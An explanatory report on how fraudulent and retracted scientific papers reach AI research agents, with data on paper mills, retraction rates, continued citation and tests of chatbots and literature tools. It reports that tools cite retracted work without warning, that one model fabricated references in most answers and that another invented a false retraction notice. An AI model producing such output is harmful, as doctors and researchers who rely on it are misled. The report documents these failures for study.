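# Protecting AI research agents from fraudulent and retracted science

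## How do fraudulent and retracted papers reach an AI research agent?

An AI research agent is a software system that takes a question, plans a search, retrieves and reads scientific papers, and writes a conclusion, with little human direction. It is one kind of literature tool, a term that covers any AI product that answers questions from scientific papers, including ordinary chatbots. Researchers, doctors and members of the public use these tools. Some of the papers the tools draw on have been retracted, meaning that the journal has told readers to disregard them, and others are fabricated but have not yet been caught. Either way, the tool can present false results as evidence, in an answer that looks much like one based on sound work.

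### What a retraction does and doesn't establish

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The paper itself usually stays online. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, sets out the usual grounds in its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019). It tells editors to consider retracting a paper when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether through honest error, such as a miscalculation, or through misconduct. The misconduct may be fabrication (inventing data or results) or falsification (altering real ones, for instance by editing an image). The guidelines also list plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice, unethical research, an undisclosed competing interest and serious legal trouble. Several of these grounds can apply to a paper even if all its numbers are correct.

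Journals have two notices milder than a retraction. A correction fixes an error that does not invalidate the main findings. An expression of concern warns readers of serious doubts about a paper that the journal has not retracted. COPE revised its rules in August 2025. Editors should now issue an expression of concern when the doubts are credible but the evidence is insufficient, or when an investigation will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Some expressions of concern are never resolved.

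The main reason COPE gave for the revision was systematic corruption of peer review, above all by paper mills, which are businesses that produce fraudulent papers in bulk and sell authorship on them. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills' Telegram channels and websites. The median asking price for first authorship of an academic article was 788 US dollars, and later places in the author list generally cost less. About 64% of the advertisements mentioned Scopus, a large database that scientists use to search the literature, so customers are paying partly for papers that other scientists can find.

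When a journal discovers that it has published papers from a paper mill, it often retracts them in batches. COPE wants each notice to identify the paper as one of a group affected by the same manipulation, and it recommends a fresh review for affected authors who had no part in the fraud. A batch retraction is therefore strong evidence about how a paper got published but weaker evidence about its data.

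In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the 2025 retractions by their most serious breach. Compromised peer review and paper mills made up 43%, citation manipulation 23%, and image or data manipulation 15%. The 15% understates how many retractions involve false data, because most retracted papers had several faults and MDPI counted each paper once. A paper-mill article with invented patients, for example, would be counted in the 43%. Retraction notices don't always make clear whether the data were false either, because fear of liability makes publishers write them vaguely, as MDPI points out.

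### How much retracted and fraudulent work is there?

The best-known count of retractions comes from Retraction Watch, a news site whose public database held over 68,000 by mid-November 2026. RetractBASE, a Spanish database, has more than 130,000 records, according to its *2025 insights*. Its total is higher mostly because it counts a retracted article and the retraction notice as separate records and includes withdrawals.

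Annual totals vary widely because papers are retracted in batches. The record year was 2023, with more than 10,000 retractions. In testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, Retraction Watch attributed the spike around that time to Wiley, which retracted 11,000 papers after buying another publisher, Hindawi. RetractBASE listed 6,844 retraction notices for 2025, 18.5% fewer than for 2024, but the drop may shrink or disappear because both databases were still adding records for 2025.

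Raw retraction counts also grow because scientists publish more papers. To account for this, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used a method from epidemiology in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*. They calculated the share of each year's papers that journals had eventually retracted, using 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021. The share was 0.12% for papers published in 2021, or roughly one in 800. An exponential curve fitted the three decades best, with the share doubling every 5.6 years. They stopped at 2021 because the median retraction came about two years after publication, and more recent papers had not been out long enough for their problems to be found.

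Retraction rates don't measure fraud directly, because a journal that never investigates its papers would have no retractions. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) found rates ranging from about 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. He told Retraction Watch, in *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), that the spread reflects "different editorial cultures and detection strategies, not just different levels of misconduct."

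Estimates of the fraud that journals have not retracted are much larger and much less certain. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) pooled dozens of lists of papers that experts had labelled as probable mill products. The number of suspect papers per year doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Richardson (2025) warns that the pooled list has definite biases across fields and years, as one would expect when volunteers choose where to look. The team also built a statistical model of the rate at which suspicious papers come to light. The New York Times (2025) reported that they used it to estimate that the true number of mill products may be 100 times the number they had identified. This estimate could be far off because it extrapolates from detected papers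 to undetected ones.

A group including researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) trained a language model to distinguish paper mill papers from genuine ones by their wording, as described in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), published in *The BMJ*. The group used 2,202 known fakes, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, and then ran the model over 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged more than 260,000, nearly one in ten, as Mathur (2026) reported in *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide*. The researchers stress in QUT's announcement (2026) that these are not confirmed cases of fraud and that human specialists should check them. Some honest authors write in the same formulaic way. Even if half of the flagged papers were genuine, the rest would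 make up about 5% of the cancer literature, roughly forty times the share of all 2021 papers that journals have retracted.

### One fabricated trial, step by step

Suppose a paper mill invents a trial in which 120 patients took either a herbal extract or a placebo, and the extract halved knee pain. A journal publishes the trial. Some months later, a doctor asks a research agent whether the extract works.

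The agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. The model first plans the search by breaking the question into parts, such as which trials exist, how large the effect is, and what the side effects are. It then writes search queries and sends them to one or more databases of papers.

The databases rank records largely by how well they match the query. Our trial ranks well because its title and abstract contain the name of the extract, the word "randomised" and a clear positive result. Chauhan (2026) notes in *Dead Science Walking* that a query framed around a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it more than the records of failed attempts. The ranking therefore tends to favour supporting papers, whatever the state of the evidence.

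In the next step, retrieval, the system places the documents it has fetched into the language model's input, often only as an abstract or a few passages. The model receives the claim that the extract halved pain and that the result was statistically significant. It has no access to the patients, the clinic or the raw records, none of which exist in this case.

The model then summarises the paper, which can remove evidence of fraud. A summary such as "A randomised trial of 120 patients found a 50% reduction in pain" keeps the claim but omits the table of patient characteristics, the recruitment dates and the decimal places, which might have revealed the fraud. Summaries can also overstate a claim. Chauhan cites a 2025 comparison in which language models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26% to 73% of cases, though the models tested are now well out of date.

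Finally, the agent writes an answer that cites the invented trial alongside four genuine trials that found little effect. It describes the evidence as "mixed but promising" and lists five correctly formatted references. If someone posts that answer online, another agent may later retrieve it and treat it as additional evidence.

Chauhan estimates how much such steps compound by multiplying factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation, which gives an amplification of about 2.2. The paper is about the shortage of published negative results, not fraud, and its factors are educated guesses that nobody has measured in a working agent. The direction of the argument still seems right, because no step in the sequence above would remove the fabricated trial unless someone had designed it to.

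### Three routes in

The doctor's agent met the trial through a search. The same trial could have arrived by two other routes, and each hides something different.

Fraudulent and retracted papers can reach an agent through its language model's training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict text that includes scientific papers. The weights don't store those papers as separate records that someone could remove, but they make the model likely to repeat certain claims. If a dozen articles repeated the trial's result, the model's output may include the claim that the extract relieves knee pain, with no source to look up. The weights also lack any retraction issued after the training data ended. Because the median delay before retraction is about two years, they will lack most retractions of papers published shortly before the cut-off.

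When an agent retrieves research to answer a question, it is at least working with a named paper, which usually has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to each article. But the paper's retraction status often goes missing. A retraction notice is normally a separate document, and a system that cuts papers into passages may fetch a paragraph from the results section without the word "retracted" that the publisher added to the title. Chauhan writes that a system cannot give less weight to retracted evidence "if retraction status is absent from the context."

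A retracted paper can also reach an agent as a preprint, a version its authors posted before peer review. Many biomedical papers first appear this way, and a journal's retraction does not automatically reach the preprint. A study summarised in infoDOCKET's *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022) checked three large preprint servers and identified 30 retractions of the linked journal versions. That number is small and some years old, but each retraction left a second copy of the paper that a search could find. Databases also rarely remove bad journals. MEDLINE, Scopus and Web of Science remove fewer than 100 journals a year, according to *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson's own summary of the 2025 fraud study, and Web of Science alone covers more than 22,000.

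**Files that a user uploads** don't update when a journal retracts a paper. A PDF saved in 2022 still shows the paper as it stood then, and a scan or manuscript draft may also lack a DOI for looking up its current status. A spreadsheet of results that a colleague extracted from thirty papers is even harder to check, because a fabricated trial appears only as one row of averages. By choosing a file, the user also implies that it is worth reading. An advantage of uploads over the other routes is that they often contain the full paper, including the tables needed to check its numbers.

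An agent can use one route to check a paper that arrived by another. For example, if a user uploads a PDF with a DOI, the agent can search for the paper's current status if it has internet access and its instructions or its own plan include that step.

### Flagged and unflagged fraud

An agent can check whether a paper has been retracted by looking up its identifier in the Retraction Watch list, which is free to download. The check requires no judgement about the science, but it can catch only papers that a journal has already retracted. It can also miss some of those, because the list has gaps or the agent has only a preprint's identifier.

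Before a retraction notice appears, the agent has only the paper and the information surrounding it. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who investigates paper-mill papers, told Bradford in *Rising Retraction Rates*, "Without any flags, all of the literature looks clean." The agent would have to run integrity checks, which test whether the data, text, images or authorship can be trusted. These checks raise suspicion without settling whether the paper is fraudulent, and they will sometimes flag an honest paper (a false positive).

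A paper can remain unretracted for years after its journal comes under public suspicion. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) concerns a journal under investigation for suspected paper mill activity. Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The journal retracted the 119 papers in October 2026. For more than two years after the first public warning about the journal, a lookup would have found no retraction notice for those papers.

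Richardson and colleagues estimate that, on current trends, journals will eventually retract only about one in four papers produced by paper mills. If that estimate is roughly right, an agent that checked every reference against a complete and up-to-date list of retractions would still miss about three-quarters of paper-mill papers.

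## How often is retracted work still cited, and why?

Scientists go on citing papers after journals retract them, though usually less often. In biomedicine, only about one in twenty of these citations mentions the retraction. The citing papers can repeat a false result without carrying a retraction notice, so a research agent that discards a retracted trial may still pick up its finding from the introduction of a later article.

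### How many citations arrive after retraction?

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied the 7,813 papers that, as of August 2020, were marked as retracted in PubMed, the main US database of biomedical research. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, so that most authors would have had time to see the notice. On average, a paper had about 13 citations before its retraction year and 6 after it. The median after retraction was lower, at 2, because a few papers were cited far more often, one of them 844 times.

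Citations are just as uneven in a newer sample from all fields. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from nearly 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open database of citations, held 397 of them. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median number of such citations per paper was 1 and the mean was 5.6, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

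Other researchers have measured the share of new articles that cite already retracted work. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched 12.2 million articles published from 2005 to 2024. In 2005, 674 articles cited such work, or 0.18% of that year's total. In 2024, 13,927 did, or about 1.4%. (The abstract gives 1.69% for 2024, which doesn't match its own counts.) Much of the growth probably comes from the rising number of retracted papers.

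Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found a lower share, about 0.5% of biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023. The share in Cabanac and Weber-Boer's data, averaged over all its years, is 0.9%. They used a different citation database and also counted papers that publishers had withdrawn or removed, which may explain some of the difference.

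### Does retraction reduce citations?

Raw counts can't show how often retracted work is still cited, or why. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give two examples, both papers that ChatGPT had recommended to them. The first is a study of soy labels and taste by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher. Its journal retracted it in April 2017, and 19 of its 94 citations (20%) came afterwards. The second is a 2015 immunology paper that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. It received 60 of its 529 citations (11%) after retraction.

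After retraction, the immunology paper was cited 60 times in 27 months, or about 27 times a year, while the Wansink paper was cited 19 times in nine and a half years, or about twice a year. The Wansink retraction looks like the bigger failure only if we compare percentages instead of annual rates. The immunology paper had been cited roughly 50 times a year before its retraction, so its rate fell by about half. We can't tell how much of that drop the retraction caused, because most papers are cited less as they age.

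The share of a paper's citations that come after its retraction also depends on how soon the journal retracted it. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports a share of 47% for retracted nursing papers, counting from one year after the retraction. If a journal retracts a paper within months of publishing it, nearly all the paper's citations will come after the retraction, even if the notice deterred most people who would have cited it.

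To estimate how retraction affects citations, researchers need to compare retracted papers with similar unretracted ones over the same years. Mohasel Arjomandi did this for 11,788 biomedical papers retracted from 2000 to 2021, matching them with others from the same journal and publication year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. This ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that, a drop from the earlier level of about half in the first year and almost two-thirds by the second. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Kühberger and colleagues that put the drop at about 60%.

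Citations fall more after retraction for well-known papers. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers to others with the same journal, year, field and number of citations up to the retraction. Over the next five years, the retracted papers that had been cited most lost the most citations. They generally lost the most in proportion too, although some of those differences were not statistically significant. Memon and colleagues favour the explanation that people mainly pass on news of a retraction to others who already know the finding. If so, few of the people who might cite an obscure paper hear that it was retracted.

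One recent study found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi, whose work they had reported to the journals in 2019. Of these, 23 had been retracted, 79 had an expression of concern or some other notice, and 70 had none. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026), citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication whether or not a paper had a notice, and then declined at a similar rate. The notices came five years after publication on average, so in a simple before-and-after comparison they would have seemed to cause a decline that was about to happen anyway.

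Studd and colleagues think their result applies widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, is less convinced. The Studd study covers only 23 retractions, all from one author, so it is much weaker evidence than the matched comparisons of thousands of papers. It does suggest that a late retraction can make no visible difference.

### How many citations mention the retraction?

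Hsiao and Schneider also checked whether citing articles acknowledged the retraction. They gathered 13,252 post-retraction citation contexts, mostly single sentences, from open-access biomedical articles. They searched each context and the surrounding text for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The search would have missed an author who called a paper "discredited", so the true figure may be slightly higher. Most of the earlier studies they list found rates between 3% and 8%.

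Citations of notorious retracted papers are more likely to mention the retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was fully retracted in 2010, and 72% of the citations that one team examined from 2011 to 2018 noted the retraction. For two retracted COVID-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%.

Some of these citations are legitimate. An author may cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it, to study scientific fraud, or to explain why a review left it out. Among the 722 contexts, 9% used the paper as an example of problematic science and 5% explained its exclusion. The largest group, 63%, mentioned it as related work, often to describe how a field had developed. A few of those authors still defended the finding. One article acknowledged the retraction of a study on predicting lung cancer patients' response to a drug, then added that other published evidence supported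 the result. But legitimate discussion can account for only a small part of the total, because so few citations acknowledge the retraction.

### Why do scientists keep citing retracted papers?

One reason is that journals take a long time to retract papers. The median delay was about 2.7 years for biomedical papers retracted after January 2024, according to Mohasel Arjomandi, and Hsiao and Schneider found a paper from 1975 that its journal retracted in 2020. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, found that most papers no longer get much online attention by the time a journal retracts them. Before any notice appeared, 469 articles had cited the immunology paper. The citing authors did nothing wrong, but their articles are still in the databases, and an agent can retrieve them.

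A paper can also be retracted after an article citing it has been submitted but before that article is published. Publication delays can't explain most of the citations, though. Hsiao and Schneider excluded citations from the year of retraction to account for these delays, and The Scientist reported that many of the articles citing retracted COVID-19 papers were submitted after the retractions.

Even when a retraction notice exists, a database may not show it. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into a list of 49,924 items. For 21% of the items, at least one database recorded a retraction and another that covered the item did not. The retraction label was missing from 32% of the listed items covered by Scopus, 7% of those covered by Crossref and 4% of those covered by Web of Science.

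These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Of the 201 items the team checked by hand, 57% were retracted papers and 29% were retraction notices, which a database need not label as retracted. Still, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items and again found low agreement.

The best lists of retracted papers have gaps too. Mohasel Arjomandi found 3,205 papers that PubMed marked as retracted but were missing from Retraction Watch's database in October 2026. PubMed, in turn, had not flagged about 11% of the retracted papers that Retraction Watch listed with a PubMed number.

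Publishers now label their own copies of retracted papers fairly reliably. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found a watermark on 93.5% of 108 retracted studies. Labels more often get lost in databases and reference managers. When a reader who commented on the Asemi story exported the records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in one batch, the retraction appeared only in a field for article type, and the reference manager EndNote gave no alert. Milder notices can be even harder to find. Studd and colleagues replied that two publishers had posted notes of concern on the web pages of Asemi's trials, but that databases had not indexed them.

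Unlabelled copies saved before the retraction also stay in circulation. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Secret Life of Retracted Articles* describes retracted papers remaining for years on public websites, in university repositories and in scientists' personal libraries. Developers also train language models on saved copies of papers. Gracia estimates that one public collection of scientific papers, peS2o, contains about 12,200 papers that journals retracted before December 2022. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

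Authors also copy references from earlier papers, sometimes without opening the paper they cite. Journal Metrics (2026), a company blog, attributes the problem to reference lists built from previous articles and old exports, but it gives no data. This copying is hard to measure because a copied reference looks the same as one the author has read.

There is better evidence that the findings themselves get passed along. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper, in which 35 articles described its methods or results after the retraction. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Checking the reference lists of those 23 articles against a list of retractions would not have revealed the connection.

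### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia spreads retracted findings to the public and is a common source of training data for language models. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the Retraction Watch database with the edit histories of English Wikipedia articles and found 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without mentioning the retraction. The other 28.4% mentioned it from the start. The citations that needed correcting stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

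That figure depends on a strict definition of a correction, under which an editor had to remove the citation or put a warning in the body of the article. A program called RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against the Retraction Watch database and flags the retracted ones, but the study didn't count flags that appeared only in the reference list. An AI system might therefore see one of these flags if it reads the references, but it would not if it retrieves only a paragraph of the article.

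Wikipedia editors corrected citations sooner when RetractionBot had flagged them. They were slower with papers that had many academic citations, perhaps because such papers seem harder to challenge. Memon and colleagues found the opposite in journals, where the most-cited papers lost the most citations.

The time that Wikipedia citations to retracted papers stayed up also varied by field. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026). Readers may therefore act on retracted health research that typically stays cited for about five years.

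By October 2024, Wikipedia articles that cited retracted papers without a warning in the text had received more than 250 million page views. Shi and colleagues got this total from a cruder keyword search, and many of those visitors would never have reached the sentence with the citation. Retracted papers make up about 0.034% of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites, so a randomly chosen article is unlikely to rely on one. The risk is higher for a narrow question, where a single retracted study may have supplied much of what the article says.

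## Do AI literature tools notice that a paper has been retracted?

AI literature tools often miss retractions. In tests from 2024 to 2026, chatbots and research tools regularly cited retracted papers, summarised them or rated them highly without a warning. They did better when the retraction was well known or when the tool searched the open web.

A language model without internet access can only report a retraction that its training data covered. A tool that searches the web or a database of papers could look the retraction up, but many don't, and some retrieve the retraction label and then leave it out of the answer. Few of the tests recorded whether a tool had searched before it answered, so we can't always tell why it missed a retraction.

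### Models relying on their training

The most direct test is *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026). Thelwall ran, offline, three downloadable models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The study gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The papers were among those that had drawn the most attention online, and all were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Training data would contain much less about most retracted papers.

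GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers, so they weren't simply guessing. But for 125 of the papers, none of the three reported a retraction.

The models often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce, but the journal's notice said that the paper misreported where its materials came from and how the authors had made and processed their measurements. When the models missed a retraction, they often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of one, which was true because Thelwall had deliberately left such signs out.

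The models rarely reported that an unretracted paper had been retracted. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight MDPI journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one about 48,800 times. Given the full text, they made 55 false reports and about 49,000 correct denials, though nearly half the responses were missing or in the wrong format. One false report included a complete retraction notice that described a finding of plagiarism and named a journal that had never published the article. The models probably weren't reacting to real mistakes, since they reported "clear errors" in most of the unretracted papers too.

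Because retractions are rare, even an error rate of about 0.06% on titles and abstracts can make most of a model's flags wrong. If one paper in 800 is retracted, the share for 2021, a collection of 100,000 papers would contain 125 retracted ones. A model that recognised 15% of them would correctly flag about 19, but it would also flag about 57 sound papers, so three in four of its flags would be wrong. The real proportion would probably be higher, because 15% is the rate for famous papers.

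Another study found far more papers wrongly identified as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. Another fifty were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other authors called J. Boldt.

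On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The difference suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on Boldt's reputation. Thelwall's prompts left out authors' names, which may be one reason they produced so few false reports. When Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had become more hedged, such as saying that a paper was "worth double-checking".

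### When nobody asks about retraction

A doctor who asks whether a treatment works is unlikely to ask whether each paper behind the answer is still considered reliable. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would mention such problems without being asked. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent papers and asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. Most of the papers were retracted, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism.

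None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Average scores for 73% of the papers fell between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading") on the scale the UK uses to assess university research. The model's training cut-off explains few of these omissions, because only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious concerns after that date.

The test accidentally included two more papers that had a retraction notice in place of their abstract. The team excluded both from the results, but their average scores were 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so the model apparently scored a paper much lower when its input included the notice.

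Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive to some degree. Some of those answers may have been correct, since a retracted paper's claim can still be true, but at least one of the claims was false. The model agreed all ten times that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, even though the species' only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper describing it in 2012. The model consistently expressed doubt about only five claims. Three of these were about COVID-19, a topic with many public warnings and one for which OpenAI may have added safeguards.

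A plausible explanation for missed retractions is that training data contains much more text repeating a typical paper's finding than mentioning its retraction, because most later citations don't acknowledge the retraction. Thelwall suggests that a model may lose what it learned about a retraction, or may store it in a form it rarely recalls when given the paper's title and abstract. The tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

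Models seem to use a document's status much more reliably when the input states it. Gracia showed five models two versions of each of 59 passages of EU law, one containing an error and one with the official correction. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

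This test concerned laws, not science, and it was easy because the label practically gave the answer. But the result is consistent with what happened with the two retraction notices. Gracia also asked the models about the passages without showing them any documents, and only one answer in 295 was some form of "I don't know." A user would therefore rarely get a hint that the model lacked the correction.

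### Tools that search the literature

Giving a model access to papers should help if it also gets their current status. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools from June to September 2025. Six were general chatbots, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were made for research.

The team asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, and asked every question twice. Using only keywords, they first asked for an overview of the topic and then for relevant articles. They then asked for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, how many it included in its overviews without a warning, and how often repeating a question changed its score.

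| Tool | All five correct (of 15 papers) | In overviews without a warning (of 15 papers) | Score changed on repeat (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

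The first column understates how well the tools did on individual questions. A tool failed on a paper if any of its five answers was wrong, and the team marked an answer wrong if it called a retracted paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted. A tool that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with errors spread at random, would get all five right for only about five papers in 15.

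The scoring was lenient in that it counted leaving the retracted paper out of an overview as correct, even if the tool had failed to find it. The team later checked how well the tools could find comparable papers that were not retracted. The tools found them in up to 90% of cases, but they had been updated by then.

The sample was also unusual because it combined the ten most-cited retracted papers, including Andrew Wakefield's on autism and a trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, with the five retracted closest to 23 May 2025. So much has been written about the famous papers that a model could have learned of their retractions in training. A tool would almost certainly have had to look up the recent retractions. An ordinary retracted paper, with few citations and a notice several years old, belongs to neither group. Labenbacher and colleagues say that the tools mishandled both groups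 equally, but 15 papers are too few to rank the tools or compare the groups with confidence.

Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research products did worst because their databases were out of sync with sources such as PubMed, though the study couldn't establish the cause. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* (2025), librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, report a small test that suggests another possible cause. They looked at one breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. SciSpace had stored the original PDF without a retraction mark. When asked whether the paper was retracted, its chat function replied that this was "not discussed in the paper." A tool that can read only the stored text can't detect a retraction made after that text was saved, however good its language model is.

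OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, covered only some of Labenbacher's papers. It did well on the topic overviews but poorly at identifying the retracted papers.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports a June 2025 test of four research tools that used more typical questions, based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus referenced 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools noted a retraction.

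The set of papers came from an earlier study by Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee. In that study, ChatGPT running on GPT-4o referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. (Labenbacher and colleagues give a figure of more than 70% for what appears to be the same study, which doesn't match the magazine's counts.)

When the magazine tested Consensus again in August, after the company had added better retraction data, Consensus cited five of the papers, down from 18. So large a change within two months suggests that the main fault was in the search index, not the language model. Labenbacher and colleagues tested a July version of Consensus, so their result may have been out of date when they published it.

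Much of the missing retraction data was available for free. A tool that checked the open database OpenAlex would have found a warning for 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's random sample. That sample covered only retractions at least two years old, and newer ones are probably harder to catch.

### Finding the paper without mentioning the retraction

Some tools found retracted papers and reported their status, but not consistently. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. Each question restated a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. The right answer was therefore usually to name the retracted paper, so the important measure was whether the model also warned about the retraction.

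ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them, or 62%. Grok based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32, or 46%. DeepSeek made up references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the fact that it used only one retracted paper, without a warning, doesn't show caution. None of the three called any of the 20 sound comparison papers retracted.

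Yao and colleagues found the papers for their study by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction" alongside "stem cell". PubMed is free, so anyone could have found the retractions the same way. ChatGPT still did not mention the retraction in 28 answers that relied on a retracted paper.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran smaller tests in June 2025 that help show why results vary so much. He describes them in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Retrieval-augmented generation means answering from retrieved documents.

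Tay first tested the tools on a retracted 2020 study of mentorship in *Nature Communications*. The retraction had been widely discussed. Elicit's paper-finding mode and Ai2 ScholarQA reported it. The "Deep Research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, which run long searches of the general web, also reported it. Scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the study without a warning, and Scopus AI left the study out.

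The second paper, also from 2020, had been the subject of one Retraction Watch post and one brief comment on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers. Ai2 ScholarQA summarised it with no warning. The tool had probably done better with the first paper because other articles discussed that retraction, whereas nobody had written such articles about the second. The OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research modes found the Retraction Watch post and reported the retraction.

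Undermind missed the famous retraction and caught the obscure one, the reverse of Ai2 ScholarQA. Its record of the obscure paper had the word "RETRACTED" in the title. Two papers are too few to establish how often any tool succeeds, but the contrast shows that catching a retraction can depend on one word in a database record.

Even when a retraction was correctly recorded, AI tools sometimes left it out of their answers. The search pages of scite and Primo marked retracted papers as such, but their AI assistants summarised those papers without mentioning the retractions. MSK Library found that Elicit's summary of the breast cancer paper also didn't mention the retraction, although the word "RETRACTED" ran through the paper's full text. Either the software didn't pass the label to the model, or the model omitted it from the summary.

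The tools failed most consistently with uploaded files. Tay gave a PDF of a retracted paper to several of them, including Google's NotebookLM, ChatGPT running OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They summarised it without a warning, whether or not "RETRACTED" ran in bold across the page.
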